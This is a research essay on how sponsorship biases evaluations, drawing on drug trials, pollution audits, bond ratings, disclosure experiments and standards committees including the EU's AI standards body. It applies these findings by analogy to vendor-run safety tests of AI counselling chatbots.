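In July 2005, the leading medical journals began requiring trials to be registered, which should have made it harder for companies to hide unfavorable trials, if they were doing so. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was close to zero among registered trials, but these supplied only 12% of the data, and the difference from unregistered trials was of borderline statistical significance.

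Registration may not be the only cause of the improvement. A 2007 US law required companies to report results, and lawsuits and publicity over antidepressants also made hiding trials riskier. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role but that much of the improvement might have happened without them. The newer trials in their study were also about three times as large as the older ones, so their results varied less by chance, which left less room for selective publication to distort the evidence.

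Enforcement was poor throughout. Many journals kept publishing unregistered trials, and only about a quarter of registered trials reported results. Even so, outsiders can use a register to count missing trials, which is how Oostrom got her figure of four trials for every one she could see.

### Comparators, doses and wording

Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs, so her estimate leaves out whatever a sponsor gains by choosing a favorable comparison. Among 157 trials of biologic drugs in leading journals, those with industry funding were more likely to use a placebo or no comparison at all, according to *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the one doctors already prescribe.

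A sponsor can also choose a strong rival and give it at the wrong dose. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for trial protocols, warns that too low a dose of the rival makes the sponsor's drug seem more effective than it is, while too high a dose causes more side effects and makes the sponsor's drug seem safer. Heres and colleagues found possible examples of each. By the mid-1990s, studies had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses and sometimes allowed 12. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20.

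Heres and colleagues say they can't prove that these choices changed any result. Oostrom found similar doses across sponsors, which is also a reason for caution, but most of her trials were of antidepressants, and doses may matter more for antipsychotics.

Sponsors also influence how well a drug has to perform. A non-inferiority trial tries to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and the researchers decide how much worse is acceptable. The wider they set this margin, the easier it is to get a favourable result. In two of the antipsychotic trials, a drug could count as equivalent with just over 60% of its rival's effect. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* found that 55 of 57 industry-funded non-inferiority or equivalence trials had favourable results.

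The last opportunity comes when the researchers write up the results. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 industry-funded network meta-analyses, which pool many trials to compare several drugs at once, with 25 others. All of the industry-funded analyses reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the others, but the estimated benefits did not differ importantly where they could be compared. In cancer research, Haslam, Tuia and Prasad (2023) found in *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* that funding from a company with a stake in the result was associated with about four times the odds of a favourable conclusion, although the interval was very wide (1.27 to 13.71). Measures of study quality showed no difference.

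Heres and colleagues also found reports that omitted side effects known to be common with the sponsor's drug, such as weight gain with olanzapine. Nobody has measured the frequency of these omissions precisely enough to answer the question about harms that the Cochrane review left open.

### Newer reviews and contrary results

More recent research suggests that the average bias may be modest. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, compared 2,725 trials, each only with others that addressed the same medical question. A ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials reported larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), so there may have been no difference.

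The average combined two groups of studies with different results. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies that considered only the source of the money, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies that considered whether the funder could influence the trial. The second ratio means that trials open to the funder's influence exaggerated benefits by about 12%. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but it rests on only eight studies and they want others to confirm it. If it is confirmed, a vendor that pays a university to build a test and has no further involvement is less worrying than one that helps to choose the questions.

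A larger project by many of the same researchers may settle the question. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues gathered data on 4,936 trials for *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data gave an estimate of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), a small but fairly clear exaggeration of effects in commercially funded trials.

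Studies in some fields have found no sponsor effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of benefits in cardiovascular trials, though 88% of its trials had industry funding, which left few others for comparison. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand-surgery trials, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

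These findings conflict with Cochrane's less than they appear to. Cochrane's main figures count how often results are favourable, and a small increase in the measured effect can make many borderline results favourable. Comparing only similar trials also removes some of the advantage a sponsor gains by choosing a weak competing treatment. None of these reviews can fully account for unpublished trials.

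### The same choices in an AI test

Each of the sponsors' opportunities has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Choice | In a drug trial | In a safety test of a counselling chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A placebo or a weak rival | An outdated chatbot, or none |
| Dose | Too much or too little of the rival's drug | A rival with poor instructions or its safety features switched off |
| Outcome | A generous margin for "not much worse" | A low pass mark, or cases with only open statements of suicidal intent |
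| Publication | Failed trials stay unpublished | Only the best of several runs appears |
| Wording | An abstract that stresses the good news | A press release that turns one score into "clinically safe" |

Drug trials and AI evaluations differ most in cost. According to Oostrom, a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. That would be enough to run all the systems in the *IBIB* benchmark about 140,000 times. Low costs make it easier for outsiders to check a vendor's score, but they also let a chatbot vendor run ten versions of a test and publish only the best result. Few drug companies would pay for ten trials in order to publish one.

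AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues could count the antidepressant trials missing from the published literature because companies had to submit all their trials to the FDA. No regulator holds a complete set of a chatbot vendor's tests, so nobody can work out how much the vendor's published scores are inflated.

Oostrom's method doesn't depend on such files. Researchers could compare how chatbots A and B score against each other when A's vendor, B's vendor and an outsider each run the test. They would have to work quickly, though. Prozac is still the molecule the FDA approved in 1987, but a vendor may replace its chatbot several times a year, so two tests under one product name may be tests of different chatbots.

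A vendor that builds its own AI benchmark can also invent the scoring method, as well as choose the test cases and the grader. Drug companies mostly can't invent their own scale. About 85% of the antidepressant trials in Oostrom's data used the Hamilton scale, a standard way for clinicians to score depression, and she compared the trials on standard outcomes. The drug figures therefore don't include what a company could gain by inventing the scale, so they may understate the bias in AI tests that vendors build for themselves.

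## Experiments on paying testers and disclosing conflicts

Drug companies choose which trials to fund, so comparing trials by sponsor can't fully separate a sponsor's influence on the results from its choice of trials. Researchers can instead change who pays a tester, or what the tester has to disclose, and see whether the results change. They have done this with pollution auditors, bond raters and students guessing the value of coins in a jar. None of these people were testing AI, so the findings apply to AI evaluation only by analogy.

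### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly report from an outside auditor that the factory chooses and pays. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. An auditor that files false reports can lose its certification, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

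Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. For the chosen factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever it reported. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

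Late in the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at some of these other factories. Auditors there had reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit and 73% were just under it (75% to 100% of the limit). The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the factory was complying.

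The new arrangement cut false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more violations at the factories where they had a fixed fee and faced checks, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

The factories with the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern reflects how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average reduction is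 uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of these changes would do little alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the bill. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and do no extra work.

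The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the factories in the new scheme had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. That suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped, because auditors reported more accurately at factories outside the scheme after the colleges had recently checked their work.

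Anyone who proposes a pooled fund for AI evaluation can therefore cite Gujarat as evidence for the whole package, but not for the fund alone.

### A rating agency that changed who paid it

Standard and Poor's (S&P) rates how likely companies are to repay their bonds. In July 1974 it switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

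*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to match Moody's. This lowered issuers' borrowing costs by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

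Ratings can also rise because the agency has learned something good about the company. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became better and faster at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, compared with agencies that still charged investors. Companies that received more optimistic ratings also later earned higher profits. The paper's explanation is that a paying issuer shares more private information with the agency.

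Both studies found that ratings became more favourable, but they differ on whether the higher ratings were justified. Both could be partly right, because an agency can learn more about its clients and still rate them too generously. Better information does not easily explain why ratings rose only for issuers from which S&P had more to gain, unless those issuers also shared more information with it.

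An AI evaluator could face the same trade-off. A vendor that hires an evaluator may give it conversation logs, unreleased versions of the chatbot and time with engineers. An evaluator working for a clinic might have less reason to favor the vendor but also know less about the product.

### What the 2008 crisis adds

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high ratings to many securities backed by risky home loans. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings that had contributed to the crisis, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or other debts. The agency's monitoring team judged these more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments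 predicted later downgrades.

There is also evidence that companies shop for ratings, as the economic models predict. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that companies' new bonds were more likely to be rated by agencies biased in the company's favour. Companies often delayed worse ratings until they had sold the bonds. These patterns were strongest for complex bonds, which are harder to rate. Bonds with inflated ratings defaulted more often, but investors noticed the bias and demanded higher interest on them. A clinic would need to know a lot about AI evaluators to adjust for their bias in a similar way.

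It is less clear how much of the crisis was due to issuers paying for ratings. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* found that standards for safer corporate bonds tightened by about 1.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) between 2002 and 2007. Issuers paid for those ratings too, so issuer payment alone can't explain why mortgage ratings were so generous.

Mortgage securities were newer, and the market for them was growing fast. Moody's employees also testified that after the company went public, it encouraged them to focus more on revenue and market share. That pressure fits the credit-ratings model by Bolton and colleagues, in which agencies rate their biggest clients more leniently.

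In 2008, New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed that issuers must pay upfront, much as that model recommends. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors or raters.

Making buyers pay doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may want good ratings too. Rules often require financial institutions to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor may want a bond that pays high interest but has a safe rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. In an experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings were biased towards their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company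 had sophisticated investors. Similarly, a hospital that has signed a three-year contract for a chatbot might prefer an evaluator that passes it.

### Advisers who disclosed their conflicts

Disclosure tells readers about a payment without changing it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment that he published with George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005. They assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own guess.

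Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers in one group were also paid according to the estimators' accuracy, while advisers in the other two groups earned more if the estimators guessed too high. In one of these conflicted groups, estimators saw a note in large bold type below the suggestion disclosing how the adviser was paid.

| | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
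|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| How far the suggestion exceeded the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00 on average. The estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase, so their guesses were $1.33 higher and less accurate. Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount what they said, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

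The experiment was flawed because people tended to underestimate the jars' value, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, close to the jars' average value of $18.16, even though individual guesses were further off. The effects on earnings were also only borderline significant.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided some of these problems by using local house prices, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 with no conflict, $236,000 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but still not by enough.

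People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know someone chose it to mislead them. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone was trying to push their answers up or down had no significant effect. Clinic staff might remember a vendor's claim that its chatbot catches 95% of crises even if they remember who paid for the test.

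Disclosing a conflict can make advisers more biased. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) lists this among the unintended consequences of disclosure but notes exceptions. Disclosure could also discourage people from accepting conflicts. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites a study of US states that made payments to doctors public. Payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose among those who had accepted more, so the rules may have reduced small conflicts without reducing large ones.

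Cain's advisers were anonymous students who had little to lose by exaggerating and could change their advice by writing down a different number. An AI evaluator can't change a result that way without lying, though it can choose easier questions or a more generous rubric. It also has a reputation to protect. These differences probably make a large increase in bias less likely, but neither experiment tested them.

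### What doctors do with a funding disclosure

Readers may also discount good evidence because of who paid for it. In a 2012 experiment, Kesselheim and colleagues gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial's methods and in whether they named a drug company as the funder, named the US government, or didn't mention funding. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024) recount in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* that doctors judged the same trial to be less rigorous when they thought a drug company had paid for it. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in better trials. But they marked down industry-funded trials whatever the quality of the methods.

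Two later experiments did not find this effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, 2014) gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of 75 real industry-funded trials. Naming the funder changed their confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.0. Adding the researchers' conflicts made no clear difference either. The experiment was designed to detect only large effects, so it could have missed a small one.

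Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to read a summary of a trial of vinquerine, an invented antipsychotic. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet they strongly agreed that companies can influence results (8.0 out of 10). They also found the trial less credible when the new drug did well. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists knew about publication bias but didn't connect their views on funding with the summary they were reading.

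The French and Dutch doctors may have differed from the Americans in training or in their relationships with drug companies. Kesselheim and colleagues used hypothetical trials, whereas the French experiment used real ones. These differences make it hard to predict how hospital managers or lawyers would react to a benchmark that names its funder.

It is also unclear how much readers should discount a vendor's test. Hughes and colleagues compared 1,532 trials in three leading medical journals and found that industry-funded trials were more likely to be double-blind and to post their results online (78% against 41%). They conclude that readers should judge a trial by its methods rather than its funder. But the sponsor effect in the Cochrane review didn't come from visibly weaker methods, so some discount may be justified. If readers apply the same discount to every vendor's test, though, a vendor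 that runs a fair one gets no credit for it.

### When the results would apply to AI evaluators

In Gujarat, the regulator chose the pollutants and set the limits, so the experiment tested ways to make auditors report honestly on a test they hadn't designed. The same package might stop an AI evaluator from misreporting a score, but neither it nor a rerun of a vendor's own test would correct a lenient rubric.

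The repeat measurements also worked because a factory changes little in the ten days that typically separated the audit from the check. A chatbot vendor would have to keep the tested version available for the check. Checkers could then often repeat the whole test, rather than a fifth of the readings as in Gujarat.

Random assignment requires enough competent evaluators. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and more firms wanted to take part than the researchers could use. If only three organizations know how to test a counselling chatbot, and two of them work for its vendor, choosing at random would achieve little. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn about a client, and longer assignments might also suit complicated AI products.

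Someone also has to act on the results. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution because they expected penalties, and even then about 30% of factories filed no report in a given year. A vendor that can refuse an unwelcome evaluator, or ignore a bad score without losing customers, has much less reason to improve its chatbot.

Disclosure helps only if readers have some idea of how much the conflict changed the result. The students with the coin jars knew which way their advisers wanted to push them but had little other information. A clinic could learn more if AI evaluators also had to disclose the test questions, the rubric and the number of times the vendor ran the test.

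## Company influence in standards committees

Vendors, clinicians and patients could write a safety test together in a committee, rather than leaving the vendor to write its own. Engineers have written standards this way for over a century, for products from boilers to electrical wiring, and the companies on these committees often sell the products the standards cover. The records of these older committees apply to AI evaluation only by analogy, but a European committee is now writing standards for AI itself.

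### How a consensus standard is made

The US National Electrical Code, a set of rules for wiring buildings, comes from the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that had more than 31,500 members in the 1980s. A federal appeals court described its procedure in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987). A panel of technical experts voted on each proposed change. If the panel approved it, members could comment, and the panel considered the comments and voted again. Members then held the final vote at the annual meeting, and the losing side could appeal to a council and then to the board. Many state and local governments adopted the finished code as law.

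In Europe, companies, researchers and campaign groups join their national standards body, which appoints experts to working groups. The experts write a draft, and a convenor judges when they have reached consensus. Any interested party in a member country can then comment in a public enquiry without joining a standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). After the enquiry, the national delegations vote.

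Most work on standards committees is unpaid. Experts usually cover their own travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees. A large company can pay someone to attend for years, and it can join several national bodies if it has offices in several countries. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, interviewed more than ten people involved in AI standards for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. An expert from a nonprofit waited nine months for access to the documents.

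### A competitor who helped interpret the code

In the mid-1960s, a company called Hydrolevel began selling a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, to prevent an explosion. Its device had a time delay, unlike the one sold by McDonnell & Miller (M&M), which dominated the market. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over one of M&M's customers, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. According to the US Supreme Court in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M executive sent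 it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply and treated it as "unofficial" so he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it.

The reply warned that with a delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level. This was misleading, because a cutoff with a delay could still act in time if it was mounted high enough on the boiler. M&M's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME answered that the code did not prohibit delays, but customers stayed wary. ASME investigated and cleared its officials without discovering James's part in the letter. His part came out when he testified before the Senate in 1975. Hydrolevel eventually kept its lawsuit and sold everything else for salvage value.

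The Court ruled against ASME six to three. Five of the six held that a standards organization is liable under antitrust law when its officials misuse its apparent authority, even if it neither approved of their actions nor benefited from them. They reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse, and that excusing ASME whenever it was unaware of the abuse would reward it for not looking. Justice Powell objected in dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed a nonprofit to potentially crippling damages.

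Something similar could happen with an AI evaluation. Suppose a standard requires counselling chatbots to respond "immediately" to suicidal statements, and one chatbot asks a clarifying question before it shows a crisis line. A committee member who works for a competitor could write an unofficial opinion that any such delay fails the standard, and the competitor's sales staff could show it to clinics. An outsider who checked only how the committee wrote the standard would miss the problem, because the wording would not have changed.

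### A vote packed by steel companies

The electrical code had long allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. In 1978 Carlon asked the fire association to allow its plastic conduit too. The expert panel first refused, then approved the proposal after more tests. The panel sent it to the annual meeting in May 1980, where a simple majority of those present would decide.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests agreed to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel interests spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke about the proposal. Members voted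 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel.

The association's balance rule limited any single interest to a third of an expert panel, but it did not apply to the annual meeting. Carlon appealed, and the board found that Allied had circumvented the association's rules without breaking them.

A jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it was immune because companies may lobby governments, even to restrain competition, and many governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). It held that a private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature, and that following the association's rules did not by itself make Allied's conduct lawful. It also said that an association cannot validate anticompetitive conduct simply by adopting rules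 that fail to guard against it.

The steel companies may also have been partly right about safety. There was a scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes when it burned in tall buildings, and the jury found that Allied acted at least partly because it genuinely believed the product was unsafe. The Supreme Court noted that the 1984 code allowed plastic conduit in buildings under three storeys. A company can sincerely believe in a safety rule that also keeps out its competitor, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is sound.

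Hydrolevel and Carlon each knew they had lost sales and could afford to sue. A lenient AI safety standard might harm no competitor. If every vendor of counselling chatbots can pass it, the harm falls on patients, who have no lost profits to claim and may never hear of the standard. Antitrust law therefore offers much less protection against a standard that is too weak than against one aimed at a competitor.

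### Presence and influence

The conduit vote is unusual because the company's effect on the result is easy to calculate. Without the company's 230 recruits, the motion would have lost by 390 votes to 164. Most committees don't vote on each sentence, and a company can change the text by supplying the first draft or asking a question at the right moment.

Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study which found that industry and consultants together made up half the participants in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and nongovernmental organizations 3%. Such counts cannot capture companies' influence because they don't show whose proposals succeeded.

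Other research comes closer to measuring outcomes. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli use surveys of companies to argue that influence over international standards depends on early information and on effective representation by national bodies. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe links a slowdown in the committees that write internet standards between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts created by the internet's commercialization. A head count would miss this effect of commercial interests, but the delay does not show that the final standards were biased.

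To show bias, a researcher would need to know who proposed each change, which changes the committee accepted, and what a more balanced group would have decided. Few committees keep such complete records, and fewer publish them.

### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in education, workplaces and courts. It requires them to be accurate and to manage risks, but leaves much of the detail to standards. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. Most companies can assess for themselves whether their systems comply.

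In 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes general requirements rather than benchmarks for particular products, but its members face some of the same choices as a benchmark's builder, such as how much bias to tolerate.

Neither organization publishes a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 people. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others identified as members in posts, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

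| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% counts consultants with companies, because consultants need not declare whose interests they represent and several interviewees suspected that large companies paid some of them. The suspicion may be correct, but if it isn't, the figure overstates the companies' share. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives, or about 13 people, worked for US corporations, about as many as came from civil society.

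The list was also incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members, the list left out 57 of them, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. Consultants may well be more likely than other members to mention the committee online, because they need to attract clients, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that such differences existed.

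The European Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's membership. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The committee's task group on inclusiveness, led by the trade union confederation, then sent members a questionnaire. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Some of the difference may come from who counts as independent, since a self-employed consultant could be classed as either independent or industry. The Commission said it held no official statistics and that the committee's online platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert.

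The standards are late. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had listed EN 18286, on quality management, in the Official Journal. It was the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The EU has meanwhile postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

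In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not making the development of EU standards for AI open or balanced enough. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026 and accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps. Two days later, the Ombudsman publicly asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

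### Does attendance amount to capture?

Getting from a list of members to the conclusion that companies have taken control of JTC 21 takes several steps:

1. People who work for companies dominate the committee.
2. They share an interest in weak standards and act on it.
3. They get the wording they want.
4. Nobody corrects it afterwards.

Whether companies dominate depends on how one counts consultants, but they may not need a majority to shape a standard. If five people write most of a draft, a company needs only a few well-prepared employees in the right group. Among seven international standards that overlapped with JTC 21's work and had a named editor, six had editors from companies. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed on, so they can't vote however their employer wishes,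 but they can influence the discussion.

It is harder to show that companies want the same thing. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders preferred standards describing best practice to enforceable requirements. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make similar points in a meeting, and later realizing that all seven had the same line manager. But industry also includes small companies and testing firms. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) criticizes unequal participation and influence in standards committees and high costs for start-ups. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association. A firm that sells tests may profit from strict requirements, while a start-up might want simple ones that a large competitor would find just as easy to meet.

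The best evidence of companies' influence on wording comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. A Microsoft employee was the editor of both the standard and the corresponding work in JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, US technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality-management standard. Critics objected that it dealt with risks to the organization, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition of risk, a company might have weighed harm to users against its own profits.

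The companies did not get what they wanted. JTC 21 went through the international text line by line, kept what fitted and changed the rest, and the Commission ruled that the original was unsuitable for the Act. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, though a sincere disagreement could have taken just as long. More than a third of JTC 21's planned standards also closely resembled international ones. Companies therefore seem to have strongly influenced the early drafts, but they did not control the final text in the one dispute with a documented outcome.

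Commission officials check the drafts, so the claim that nobody corrects them is the weakest step in the argument. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission can also refuse to list a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after it is listed. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the law's requirements, so a choice that favors vendors could pass every review as long as it meets them.

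People outside the committee cannot determine how often that happens, because CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents and their code of conduct restricts participants from identifying who said what. The Commission argues that draft standards have no legal effect and that releasing the preparatory documents would harm the two organizations' commercial interests. But publishing members' employers and clients would reveal much less about the text than publishing drafts, and would let outsiders check the head counts.

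### Why committees include companies, and what limits them

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that someone must turn legal requirements into specifications engineers can follow, and that companies are the standards' main users. An employee who maintains a chatbot may know, for example, that a proposed test can't be repeated because the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Companies may also be slower to adopt a standard written without them. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation, a critic of the process, accepts that leaving technical details to standards has some advantages, but she objects to letting private organizations make decisions about fundamental rights.

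In AI evaluation, it is useful to separate technical questions from judgments about acceptable harm. A vendor's engineer can help decide whether it is feasible to run a test on a chatbot 50 times, but she has no special authority to decide how many missed suicide warnings are acceptable, and her employer has a stake in that decision.

Balance rules are meant to limit such conflicts. The fire association's cap would have limited the steel companies to a third of a panel's seats, but it applied only to the panel. A cap also depends on knowing what interest each member represents. A panel of twelve with four vendors would satisfy a one-third limit even if two of the other members were consultants with undeclared vendor clients, though half the panel would then have ties to vendors.

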